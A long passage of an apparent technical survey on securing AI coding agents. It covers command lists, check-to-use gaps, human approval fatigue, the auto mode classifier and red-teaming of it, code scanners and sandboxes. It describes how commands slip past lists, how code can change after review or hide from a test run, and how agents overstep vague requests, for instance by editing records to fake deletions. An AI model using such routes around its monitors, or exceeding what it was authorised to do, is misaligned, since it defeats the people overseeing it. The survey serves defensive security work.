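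Chen and Lin statistically confirmed two reasons that commands get past lists. The first is ignorance of less common commands. For most operations, the less popular a command is among users of Debian, a version of Linux, the more likely it is to get past a list. The second is versatility. People may leave a harmful command off a list because it also has harmless uses. Commands that perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, against 281 for commands that perform only one. The evidence for the second reason seems weaker as evidence of motives, because a command that can do more things has more chances to get past a list even if nobody left it off on purpose.

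The study covers only file operations, so it does not measure how well lists prevent code from sending data over the network. It also assumes an attacker who knows the list and can dictate the agent's commands. That assumption is reasonable for lists in public repositories, but an agent making an honest mistake isn't looking for gaps. It will probably use the most common command for the job, which is the one the author is most likely to have listed.

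Lists look more effective in tests with running agents. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 23 coding tasks with attacks planted in their environment, and switched security settings on and off in six harnesses. Denylists and allowlists both reduced the effects of the attacks. Agents completed more of their legitimate work with denylists and slightly less with allowlists. Chen and Lin asked whether a list can be bypassed, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured how often agents bypassed one when facing a fixed set of attacks. A denylist is therefore worth having against accidents and unsophisticated attacks, but a determined attacker will probably get past it.

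An allowlist seems safer than a blocklist because it rejects whatever its author did not think of, but it fails if it permits a command that can do almost anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules permitted any Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as permitting every command.

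### When something changes after the check

A filter can correctly find a script harmless and still let harmful code run if the script changes after the check. Suppose the sales assistant saves its script to disk, and a filter reads the file and approves it. The installation script of a malicious package, still running in the background, then rewrites the file, and the computer runs code that the filter never examined.

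Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. It has been known in operating systems since at least the 1990s, typically where a privileged program checks a file and an attacker swaps it before the program opens it. The usual remedy is to combine the check and the use in one step that nothing can interrupt. A filter could, for example, load the script into memory, then check and run that same copy. This would protect the script but not any files it loads later.

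Agents leave more time for such faults, because the model must read the result of one action before choosing the next. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) took 66 office tasks from an existing benchmark, each with at least two steps, such as reading a calendar and then acting on it. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something that could have changed since an earlier step checked it. The researchers rewrote the users' prompts, monitored the agent for risky pairs of actions and merged some pairs into single actions. Merging cut the average gap between check and use from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, but all three measures together only reduced the share of runs with such a fault from 12% to 8%. The monitor relied on descriptions of the tools and recognised at most a quarter of the vulnerable sequences.

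Products have had these faults too. When Claude Code opens an unfamiliar project, it asks the user whether to trust the project. Rashidi describes a flaw, fixed in version 1.0.111, that let a project's code run before the user answered. A later flaw let a malicious project send out the user's Anthropic access keys, also before the user answered. Rashidi also identifies a broader pattern, in which systems check a permission once and never check it again. An "always allow" rule for a project's test script has this weakness, because the agent can edit the script after the user approves it.

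### How carefully people review commands

The "ask" category only works if users read the prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from its earlier figure of 93%. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. A plan describes in words what the agent intends to do, while permission prompts show one command at a time, dozens or hundreds of times a day.

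Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command among harmless ones by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

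Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts with review by a language model. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so having a person also check every command would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone working on a live company system would surely be more careful. Anthropic also ran the trial to support a change in its own product. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. Data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because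 users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work.

None of this makes it safe to remove review altogether. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a setting that skips confirmations raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%, though agents also completed more legitimate tasks. The tests were automated, and the lower rate is probably due in large part to commands that never ran because nobody approved them. Users who approve nearly everything should therefore expect much less protection.

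### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read or search files run without review, as do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits with version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a language model with instructions for deciding what to block. It has more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data to outsiders and switching off logging.

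The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If the first stage would block an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

Anthropic lets the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and makes it harder for an attacker to influence the classifier through a web page. A separate check scans incoming content for prompt injections and warns the agent about them.

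Anthropic measured the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

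The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic accepts this because frequent false alarms would make the product unpleasant to use. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday accidents, but it is based on about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits. It says that auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of important systems. The classifier still easily outperformed the people in Anthropic's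 trial, despite these error rates, because they were mostly not careful.

### Attacks on the reviewer

Attackers can adapt to a classifier much as they adapt to a list. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test its classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier using some of the successful attacks, and Apollo retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on the unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that Anthropic, unlike the PandasAI maintainers, did more than patch individual examples.

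Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with OpenAI's comparable automatic reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows this subject closely, wrote on his blog that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

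The result is little evidence of how well the classifier works. Even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier had almost nothing to block. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of such tests. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to update a rent payment according to a letter from the landlord, but an attacker has added text to the letter telling the agent to redirect a different payment. If the agent ignores this text, the test records a failed attack, even if the reviewer would have approved the redirected payment.

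Sharma and colleagues instead submitted unnecessary and harmful actions directly to the reviewer at each point in a task. The five defences they tested, including auto mode, would have permitted widely different amounts of harm. These differences did not follow from the usual success rates. Two defences that would have permitted almost the same amount of harm differed by 37 percentage points in the share of legitimate tasks they let agents finish.

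### Ambiguous requests

An independent test of auto mode found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 routine system administration requests, such as cancelling old jobs, deleting unused branches of a project or restarting a faulty service. The wording ranged from exact to vague. A fixed rule determined what each request authorised. If a user asked to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", the agent could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

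The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond its authority, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0%. The rate was this high partly because 51 of the allowed actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reach the classifier. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored objects in such files, and when the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting an object, it often edited the record instead. The overall figure is somewhat artificial, since on many real systems editing a local file would not delete anything elsewhere. But some teams do manage their servers through files in a project, and there an edit that the classifier never checks could change the servers themselves.

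The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached it (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, with nearly identical names. A reviewer can't distinguish cancelling the wrong job from cancelling the right one without knowing whose job it is. The agent could look that up, but Anthropic withholds the results of such searches from the classifier to protect it from prompt injection, which also makes honest mistakes harder to catch.

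Ji and colleagues stress that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real sessions where the agent had overstepped by accident. They tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in simulated environments in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including the state of the project's version control and whether a repository is public, but neither of these would reveal who owns a job. Naming the exact target may not be enough either, since the miss rate was 80.8% even for the most specific requests and showed no clear trend as the wording became vaguer.

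### Judging a command by its effects

Even careful review can miss harmful code if it is in a file that the command runs, as with `python3 setup.py`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which programmers use to remove old build products and rebuild a program. A reviewer who reads only the command cannot tell whether it will delete temporary files or the source code, because that depends on a file in the project called the Makefile.

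Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command but a safe tool. Without any review, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so Anthropic's own combination might do better. A stricter reviewer that read the whole conversation, but not the effects of the command, reduced harm to 17.6%, but it did so by blocking a great deal, including 61.8% of the harmless versions.

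Caper lets a command run before deciding whether to keep its changes. It saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the command in the original container without network access and records what happens. A model receives a short report of the files that changed, any passwords the command read and any connections it attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason. This resembles an edit automaton that holds back a program's actions until it has examined them. It also narrows the gap between check and use, because the system keeps the results of the same run that the model examined.

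When the reviewer read the report of the code's effects, harm fell to 7.8% and false alarms to 1.0%. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. These tasks suit Caper particularly well because they all involve file changes that it can observe directly. On a broader set of 682 tasks, replacing the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper lowered the harm rate from 14.8% to 10.0%, a useful but much smaller gain.

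Caper also observes only one run. Malicious code could detect the test environment and do nothing harmful there, or delay the damage until later, and Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt in this way. Caper cuts off the network during the run because restoring a container cannot recall an email or bring back a deleted record in a remote database. The sales assistant's script would fail without a network because it has to query the company database. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such requests to a stand-in service that records them and returns placeholder answers. The reviewer could then examine the query, but the manager would still need a real connection to get the sales figures.

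## How well do scanners find security flaws in code that agents write?

Scanners find some of the security flaws in agent-written code that a project keeps, but in most recent tests they missed about half or more, and many of their alarms were false. Language models that review code have lately done better than scanners usually do, though it is less clear how many false alarms they raise.

### What scanners look for, and when

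Most scanner rules correspond to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation maintains. For example, a rule might look for input that could overrun the memory set aside for it.

Scanners differ greatly in how much they check. CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it, which takes much longer than Semgrep's rule matching. Meta's CodeShield, designed to filter insecure code out of models' answers, combines Semgrep with plain text patterns. For *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran three scanners on the same C and C++ programs written by ten models. CodeQL reported 37 types of weakness, the commercial scanner Snyk Code reported 10, and CodeShield, which had only 23 rules for these languages, reported 3.

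The researchers also had the models write the programs again with an instruction to make them secure. CodeQL then reported fewer types of weakness than before (29), but Snyk Code reported more than before (12), so the two scanners gave conflicting results on whether the instruction had helped. The models are old now, but their age doesn't explain why the scanners' results differ.

A team can run a scanner while the model is writing, before a commit (which records a change in the project's history) or before a merge (which adds the change to the shared code). Early checks leave less code to redo, but they have to be fast. CodeQL is too slow to run after every line because it would have to rebuild its database each time. The version control program Git can start a scanner automatically before a commit, but a person or an agent can skip the scan with a single option. A check before a merge is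 harder to avoid because the service that hosts the code can run it and reject changes that fail.

### How often agents write insecure code

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 105 programming tasks on which human programmers had introduced a security flaw. The tasks came from 41 open-source projects in C and C++. For each task, the researchers went back to the version just before the flaw appeared and asked the agent to make the same change. The instructions were about 200 words long and didn't mention security. The researchers then ran the project's own tests and an attack that exploits the original flaw, and used Semgrep to check whether the agent had added a new one.

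The best combination, the open-source agent SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks. Its code failed the ordinary tests on 53.3%, and on the remaining 22.9% it passed them but either had the original flaw or triggered a new Semgrep warning. People had got all of the tasks wrong, so these results don't show that agents are worse than people.

Current models are much better at making programs work, but they still do badly on tests of this kind. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, which ask the agent to write a function, a whole file or a large part of a project. One set involves a service that runs a system command to attach a disk. The specification describes what the command must do, and the agent has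 to realise that a user's input should not be able to change the command.

The six agents tested produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and was secure, at 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. Roughly two-thirds or more of Fable 5's working programs therefore failed the security tests. Agents that took more steps did not write more secure code, and agents that secured a program in one of the three sizes rarely secured it in the others.

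These rates are surely far higher than in daily work, because every task has an opportunity for a known flaw and Wu and colleagues picked hard ones. Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested the small model GPT-5.4-mini on two benchmarks. It wrote working and secure code for 61% of the tasks in CWEval, whose solutions average about ten lines. In SusVibes, where agents edit full Python projects, it passed the security criteria on only 12%. Nobody has a good estimate of the rate across all agent-written code, but agents evidently can't be relied on to handle security when the request doesn't mention it.

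### How accurate scanners are

To measure a scanner's accuracy, researchers need to know which programs are flawed. For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had a trained reviewer read 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, each written for a task prone to one particular weakness. A second reviewer independently checked a tenth of the programs and nearly always agreed with the first. The reviewers found the relevant weakness in 39% of the programs.

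About half of the programs Semgrep flagged were sound, and it missed nearly as many flawed ones. These errors cancelled out in the total, so Semgrep classed 60% of the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61%. CodeQL flagged fewer programs and was right more often, but it found only a third of the flaws.

Lunghi and colleagues measured scanners' accuracy on three sets of Python tasks, counting only programs that worked. They used attacks or security tests to judge whether programs were secure in two sets, and a language model in the other. The table combines their results with those of Firouzi and Ghafari. If a scanner flagged programs at random, the last column would match the third column, so the gap between them shows how informative an alarm is.

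| Programs | Scanner | Programs with flaws | Flaws caught (recall) | Alarms that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 by GPT-4o | CodeQL | 39% | 34% | 67% |
| The same | Semgrep | 39% | 54% | 52% |
| The same | Both agree | 39% | 30% | 76% |
| SecEvalPlus, three models | Semgrep or Bandit | 62–87% | 4–6% | 75–83% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Semgrep or Bandit | 41% | 32% | 39% |
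| RiskyPy, three models | Semgrep or Bandit | 46–58% | 80–94% | 48–61% |

Recall varies from 4% to 94% because the flaws in some tasks fit the scanners' rules better than those in others. RiskyPy includes only tasks on which a scanner had flagged a model's solution, so high recall was almost guaranteed. Many of the flaws in SecEvalPlus have no recognisable pattern in the code. On BaxBench, the applications that scanners flagged were no more likely to be exploitable than the rest.

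Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. Chen and colleagues checked 120 programs that Semgrep had flagged and found 11.4% clearly vulnerable, 39.0% risky only under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless. Semgrep was right about 50% of them if the conditional risks count as flaws, and 11% if they don't. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to label 50 programs as secure or insecure, and the engineers agreed on only 33.

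These errors also cast doubt on research that uses a scanner to decide whether a model's code is secure. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three older methods for making models write safer code and found that scanners had overestimated security by 7 to 21 times. Between 37% and 60% of the "secure" programs didn't work. A model can remove a warning by removing the feature that caused it, and a scanner that never runs the program may not detect that the feature is missing.

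### What false alarms cost

Even a good scanner can raise mostly false alarms when flaws are rare. As an invented example, suppose an agent writes 1,000 functions, 50 of which are flawed. A scanner that flags 80% of the flawed functions and 5% of the sound ones would raise 40 true alarms (80% of 50) and about 48 false ones (5% of 950). More than half the alarms would be false because there are 19 sound functions for every flawed one.

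If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to investigate each alarm, the 88 alarms take 22 hours, including 12 hours on functions with no flaws. Ten flaws remain in the 912 functions that the scanner passed, and reviewing all of those functions at the same pace would take another 228 hours.

The alarms become less useful as agents improve. If only 5 of the 1,000 functions were flawed, the same scanner would raise 4 true alarms and about 50 false ones. A reviewer who finds a real problem in about one in 13 alarms may well stop reading them carefully, as users do with approval prompts.

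Measured error rates can be much worse than the invented ones. On CWEval, Le and colleagues found that CodeQL caught 34% of insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of secure ones. In a project with 1,000 functions, 50 of them flawed, those rates would produce 17 true alarms and 171 false ones. These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary projects, because CWEval consists of security-critical tasks and most functions in a real program do nothing that security rules cover.

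Teams can reduce false alarms by turning off the noisiest rules or by reporting only what two scanners agree on. Requiring agreement raised precision to 76% in Firouzi and Ghafari's data but left 70% of the flaws unreported. It seems reasonable for a check that blocks a merge, where every false alarm delays someone's work, as long as nobody treats a pass as evidence that the code is secure.

### Flaws with no pattern to match

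Some flaws are hard to find because they consist of something missing. Suppose the company in the earlier example allows sales staff to see only their own region's orders, and an agent writes this function for the internal site:

```python
def show_order(request, db):
    order_id = request.args["id"]
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?", [order_id])
```

The function is safe from SQL injection, but a staff member can read any region's orders by changing the number in the URL. The function doesn't check who is making the request, and the rule it should enforce appears nowhere in the code. The same function would be correct if the table held a public price list, so a scanner can't flag it without raising false alarms elsewhere.

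Lunghi and colleagues say pattern-based rules cannot detect flaws in business logic, missing permission checks or problems that depend on how a program runs. Configuration flaws are also difficult to detect, because a setting that is dangerous on a public server may be necessary on a test machine. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) used CodeQL to look for twelve types of weakness in code from seven older AI tools. CodeQL found no instances of six types, including missing authentication, but it had no queries for three of those six. The code may have been free of some of these weaknesses, but the researchers did not trust the result and had GPT-4o look for all six instead.

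Agents have trouble with the same flaws as scanners. Wu and colleagues report that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on an unstated policy. A programmer who had never heard of the regional rule would also write `show_order` without a check, so this result may be unfair to agents, but it still means that scanners are least useful where agents need the most help. Writing the access rules into the request would probably reduce these flaws more than a better scanner would.

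### Passing alerts to the model

A model can respond to an alert much faster than a person. Lunghi and colleagues tested whether alerts help a model while it is still writing code. Their system runs Semgrep, with 225 security rules, after each line the model completes, as long as the unfinished program is valid Python. When Semgrep raises an alert, the system stops the model, deletes the code from the flagged line onwards, gives the model the alert and lets it continue.

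The model received the alert in one of two ways. "Comment" adds it to the program as a note about what to avoid. "Steering" adds it to the user's message, along with a recommended fix and an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same alert comes back, Steering deletes everything and starts again, because an early choice, such as which library to import, may be causing the problem. It stops after five such interruptions.

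The researchers compared these methods with others that revise a finished program. FDSP gives the model a report from Bandit, has it propose several fixes and repeats the process. Self-Refine asks the model to criticise and improve its own work without a scanner. The table shows how DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, performed on RiskyPy, the set of tasks best suited to scanners.

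| Method | Works | Secure | Works and is secure | Output compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1× |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9× |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7× |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8× |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3× |

Steering gained about 12 percentage points and needed far less output than the methods that revise finished programs. However, it took 9.6 times as long as generating code without guidance, longer even than FDSP, because it ran the scanner after every line and restarted the model. Self-Refine did almost as well without a scanner, so much of the benefit may come simply from prompting the model about security.

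The gains did not carry over to the other tasks or models. On SecEvalPlus the scanner rarely raised an alert, so the model had little to act on. No method significantly improved the two older Qwen2.5 models on any of the three sets. These models could sometimes make a simple substitution, such as replacing an XML parser with a safer one, but they often broke programs that needed restructuring. When Semgrep flagged `eval`, DeepSeek fixed the program in 21 of 33 cases and never broke it, while the larger Qwen model fixed it in 2 of 63 and broke it in 23.

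On BaxBench, Steering reduced DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 38.9% to 28.6%. The tasks need a server open to every network address, a setting that Semgrep flags. The models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, despite the instruction to put the task first. People tend to ignore false alarms, but a model may act on them and break the program. A server that refuses outside connections can appear to work until somebody deploys it. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them.

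Results on RiskyPy also show why a scanner shouldn't be used to evaluate a system that it guides. The tests compared four scanner-guided methods with no guidance on each of the three models. Guidance significantly increased the share of working programs with no scanner alerts in all 12 comparisons, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two.

### Showing the model a working attack

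Besides alerts about code that might be dangerous, a model can be given inputs that make its program misbehave. In FALCON, a system Le and colleagues built to find such inputs, one model writes short scripts that call the new code with hostile input. The system runs the scripts in a sandbox and records what the code returns, which files it touches and which commands it starts. For `product_sales`, a script might pass in `' OR '1'='1`, and the record would show that the function returned every order.

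FALCON then decides whether the record shows a security violation. It checks for crashes first, then applies 21 fixed tests for the visible effects of known weaknesses, and asks a language model only if the answer is still unclear. It also rejects scripts that fake a success, for instance by replacing the function they should attack. About 11% of the scripts in one set of experiments failed these checks. If a real attack succeeds, the coding model receives the script, the record and the reason, and tries again.

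The researchers compared this with three other kinds of feedback over five rounds of repair on CWEval, using GPT-5.4-mini. They measured progress by the feedback system's own verdicts and by security and functionality tests that the model never saw.

| Feedback | Gain by its own verdicts (points) | Gain on hidden tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks (FALCON) | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| CodeQL alerts | 5.0 | 6.7 |
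| A model's opinion of the source code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Security tests written by a model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The model that judged source code gave steadily more favourable judgements, although the programs did not improve. Judging one recorded run is much easier than judging code, which can behave in many different ways. GPT-5.2 was right about 88% of the time when it judged recorded runs and 61% when it judged source code.

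The advantage is much smaller in full projects. On SusVibes, FALCON raised the share of tasks that passed the security criteria by 3 to 5 points, depending on the model. GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, so about three-quarters of its tasks still failed. FALCON can report only the flaws that its scripts trigger. It would probably miss the flaw in `show_order` too, because a record of the function returning an order doesn't show that the person who requested it should not have received it.

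### Models that review code for vulnerabilities

In 2024, Google's Big Sleep project used a model to find an unknown vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the affected version came out. The model started from a recent code change that was loosely related to the flaw. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now offer agents that review code changes for security problems before a merge.

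Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight current models as reviewers on 265 real changes, nearly all of which had introduced a vulnerability into one of nine major projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Each reviewer received the change, its description and the rest of the project, but no hint about the flaw. It got credit only for explaining the cause correctly, not for just pointing at the right line, and a separate model with a reference explanation judged the answers.

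The eight models each found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. The top four (Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5) each found about three-quarters, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. These four caught about half of the flaws that few other reviewers found, while the other four caught at most a fifth. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws.

This result is striking because human reviewers had let every one of these flaws through, and many depend on how distant parts of a very large program interact. Scanners have done worse on much shorter programs, though nobody ran them on these 265 changes. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A person who investigated such a report might still find the real flaw, or might dismiss the report after seeing that its explanation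 was wrong.

The software around the model also affected the results. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model in the ordinary Codex tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed, but cost more and produced more reports to read.

Models seem to be much better at finding flaws when asked than at avoiding them when nobody mentions security. GLM 5.3 found about three-quarters of the flaws as a reviewer, but it wrote working and secure code for less than a quarter of the tasks set by Wu and colleagues. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a separate security review is worthwhile even when the same model writes and reviews the code.

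The test provides much less evidence about false alarms. Yang and colleagues also gave the models repaired versions of the same changes, and the judge never found that a model had reported the repaired flaw as still present. But a report about something else could be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had recorded, and the researchers did not distinguish between these. Older evidence is discouraging. On CWEval, GPT-5.2 caught 72% of insecure cases by reading the source code but also flagged 50% of secure ones. In the example of 1,000 functions, those rates would produce 36 true alarms and about 479 false ones. Current models that can explore a whole project may be far more precise, but a team that adopts one should measure its false alarms before letting it block merges.

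## How does a sandbox confine running code, and what does it cost?

A sandbox controls what happens when code requests a resource from the operating system, such as a file or a network connection. The lightest sandboxes add a few milliseconds to a command but rely on the same kernel as everything else on the machine. The heaviest give the code its own kernel, but they can take several seconds to start and make it harder to share files with the code and monitor what it does.

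### One attempted write

Suppose a coding agent on Ana's laptop runs a Python script from a malicious package. The script tries to add a line to `/home/ana/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs whenever Ana opens a terminal. If it succeeds, the attacker's code will run again tomorrow, outside any sandbox. On Linux, the attempt goes through these steps:

1. Python's `open` function makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The script has to do this because the processor lets only the kernel control the disk.
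2. If the process has a seccomp filter, the kernel applies it first. Seccomp is a Linux feature that allows or refuses system calls by type. It can refuse every attempt to attach a new disk, for example, but it can't distinguish `.bashrc` from a project file. The request gives only the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't look up what is stored there.
3. The kernel looks up the path in the process's own view of the file system. A sandbox can change this view so that `.bashrc` is missing, read-only or a different file.
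4. The kernel checks whether the account may write to the file. The script runs as Ana, so it passes.
5. If the process is under Landlock, a Linux feature that limits a process to certain files and folders, the kernel checks those limits too. If they allow writing only in the project folder, the kernel refuses and Python reports an error.
6. If no check has failed, the kernel opens the file and gives the script a handle for writing to it.

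The kernel checks a file's path when the file is opened, but not each time the script writes through the open handle. The harness therefore has to apply the restrictions before the script starts and must not pass it any handles to files outside the project.

On a Mac, a built-in feature called Seatbelt does much the same job as Landlock. A profile lists what a process may do, and the kernel enforces it.

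### Why the rules apply to child processes

Rejecting every command that mentions `.bashrc` does not protect the file, for the same reason that reviewing `python3 setup.py` fails. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that once an application hands control to another program, it can no longer monitor or control what happens.

The kernel attaches Landlock and seccomp restrictions to the process. Any process it starts inherits them, and neither process can remove them. Codex works this way on every system it supports. OpenAI says each command starts with reduced permissions and all its descendants stay inside the same boundary.

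Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found another weakness in checks inside an application. All four general-purpose agents they studied checked file access with the same privileges they used to process messages and other input. An attacker who took over the input processing could therefore also interfere with the check, whereas a kernel check would still apply.

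### Operating-system sandboxes

Operating-system sandboxes are built mainly from Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap, a Linux tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the file system. Code in such a sandbox shares the host's kernel and usually many of its files and programs. This is convenient for coding agents, which can use the compilers and settings the user already has. The sandbox fails if the kernel has an exploitable flaw or the rules are too loose.

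These sandboxes add very little time. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor program that handles decisions a fixed rule can't make, such as whether to allow a particular web request. On an ordinary workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, while Docker, the best-known container system, took about 44 times as long to run the same command. A database ran at full speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of that speed in Docker. The supervisor's checks lengthened a network round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, which hardly matters to an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each reply from its model.

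Wang and Zheng evaluated their own system, Sandlock, and ran only ten checks of whether it enforced its rules. Sandlock passed all ten. It is not meant to defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code on machines shared by several customers.

### Containers

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and other processes. Ana's script would probably find a different `.bashrc` there, or none, and could change it without affecting her laptop. The script could reach her real files only if somebody had made them available inside the container.

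Processes in a container share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that ordinary programs can exploit also threatens the container's boundary. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted about 3,500 security flaws published for the Linux kernel in the 24 months to May 2026, though sandboxed code could not reach all of them. Over the same period it counted four in runc, the program that Docker uses to start containers, all of which could weaken the boundary with the host. Capable models can find and use known container weaknesses, so running untrusted code in outdated containers is risky.

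### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host's kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls. When Ana's script tries to open `.bashrc`, the request goes to the Sentry, which looks for the file among those the container may use. A helper called the Gofer handles files on the host.

gVisor's Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some things, but a filter limits it to 84 of the more than 400 types of system call. Malicious code would usually have to take over the Sentry and then escape through those 84. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three published flaws in gVisor over the same period, none of which let code escape to the host.

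The Sentry has to imitate Linux, so some programs do not work in it. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor lacks some system calls and therefore supports fewer programs than Docker. gVisor also slows down file access. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare company's agents, reading files in sequence took roughly 20–40% longer, and each new network connection took an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice these delays because the model needed 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, but someone compiling a large program might, because that involves reading thousands of files.

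### Virtual machines

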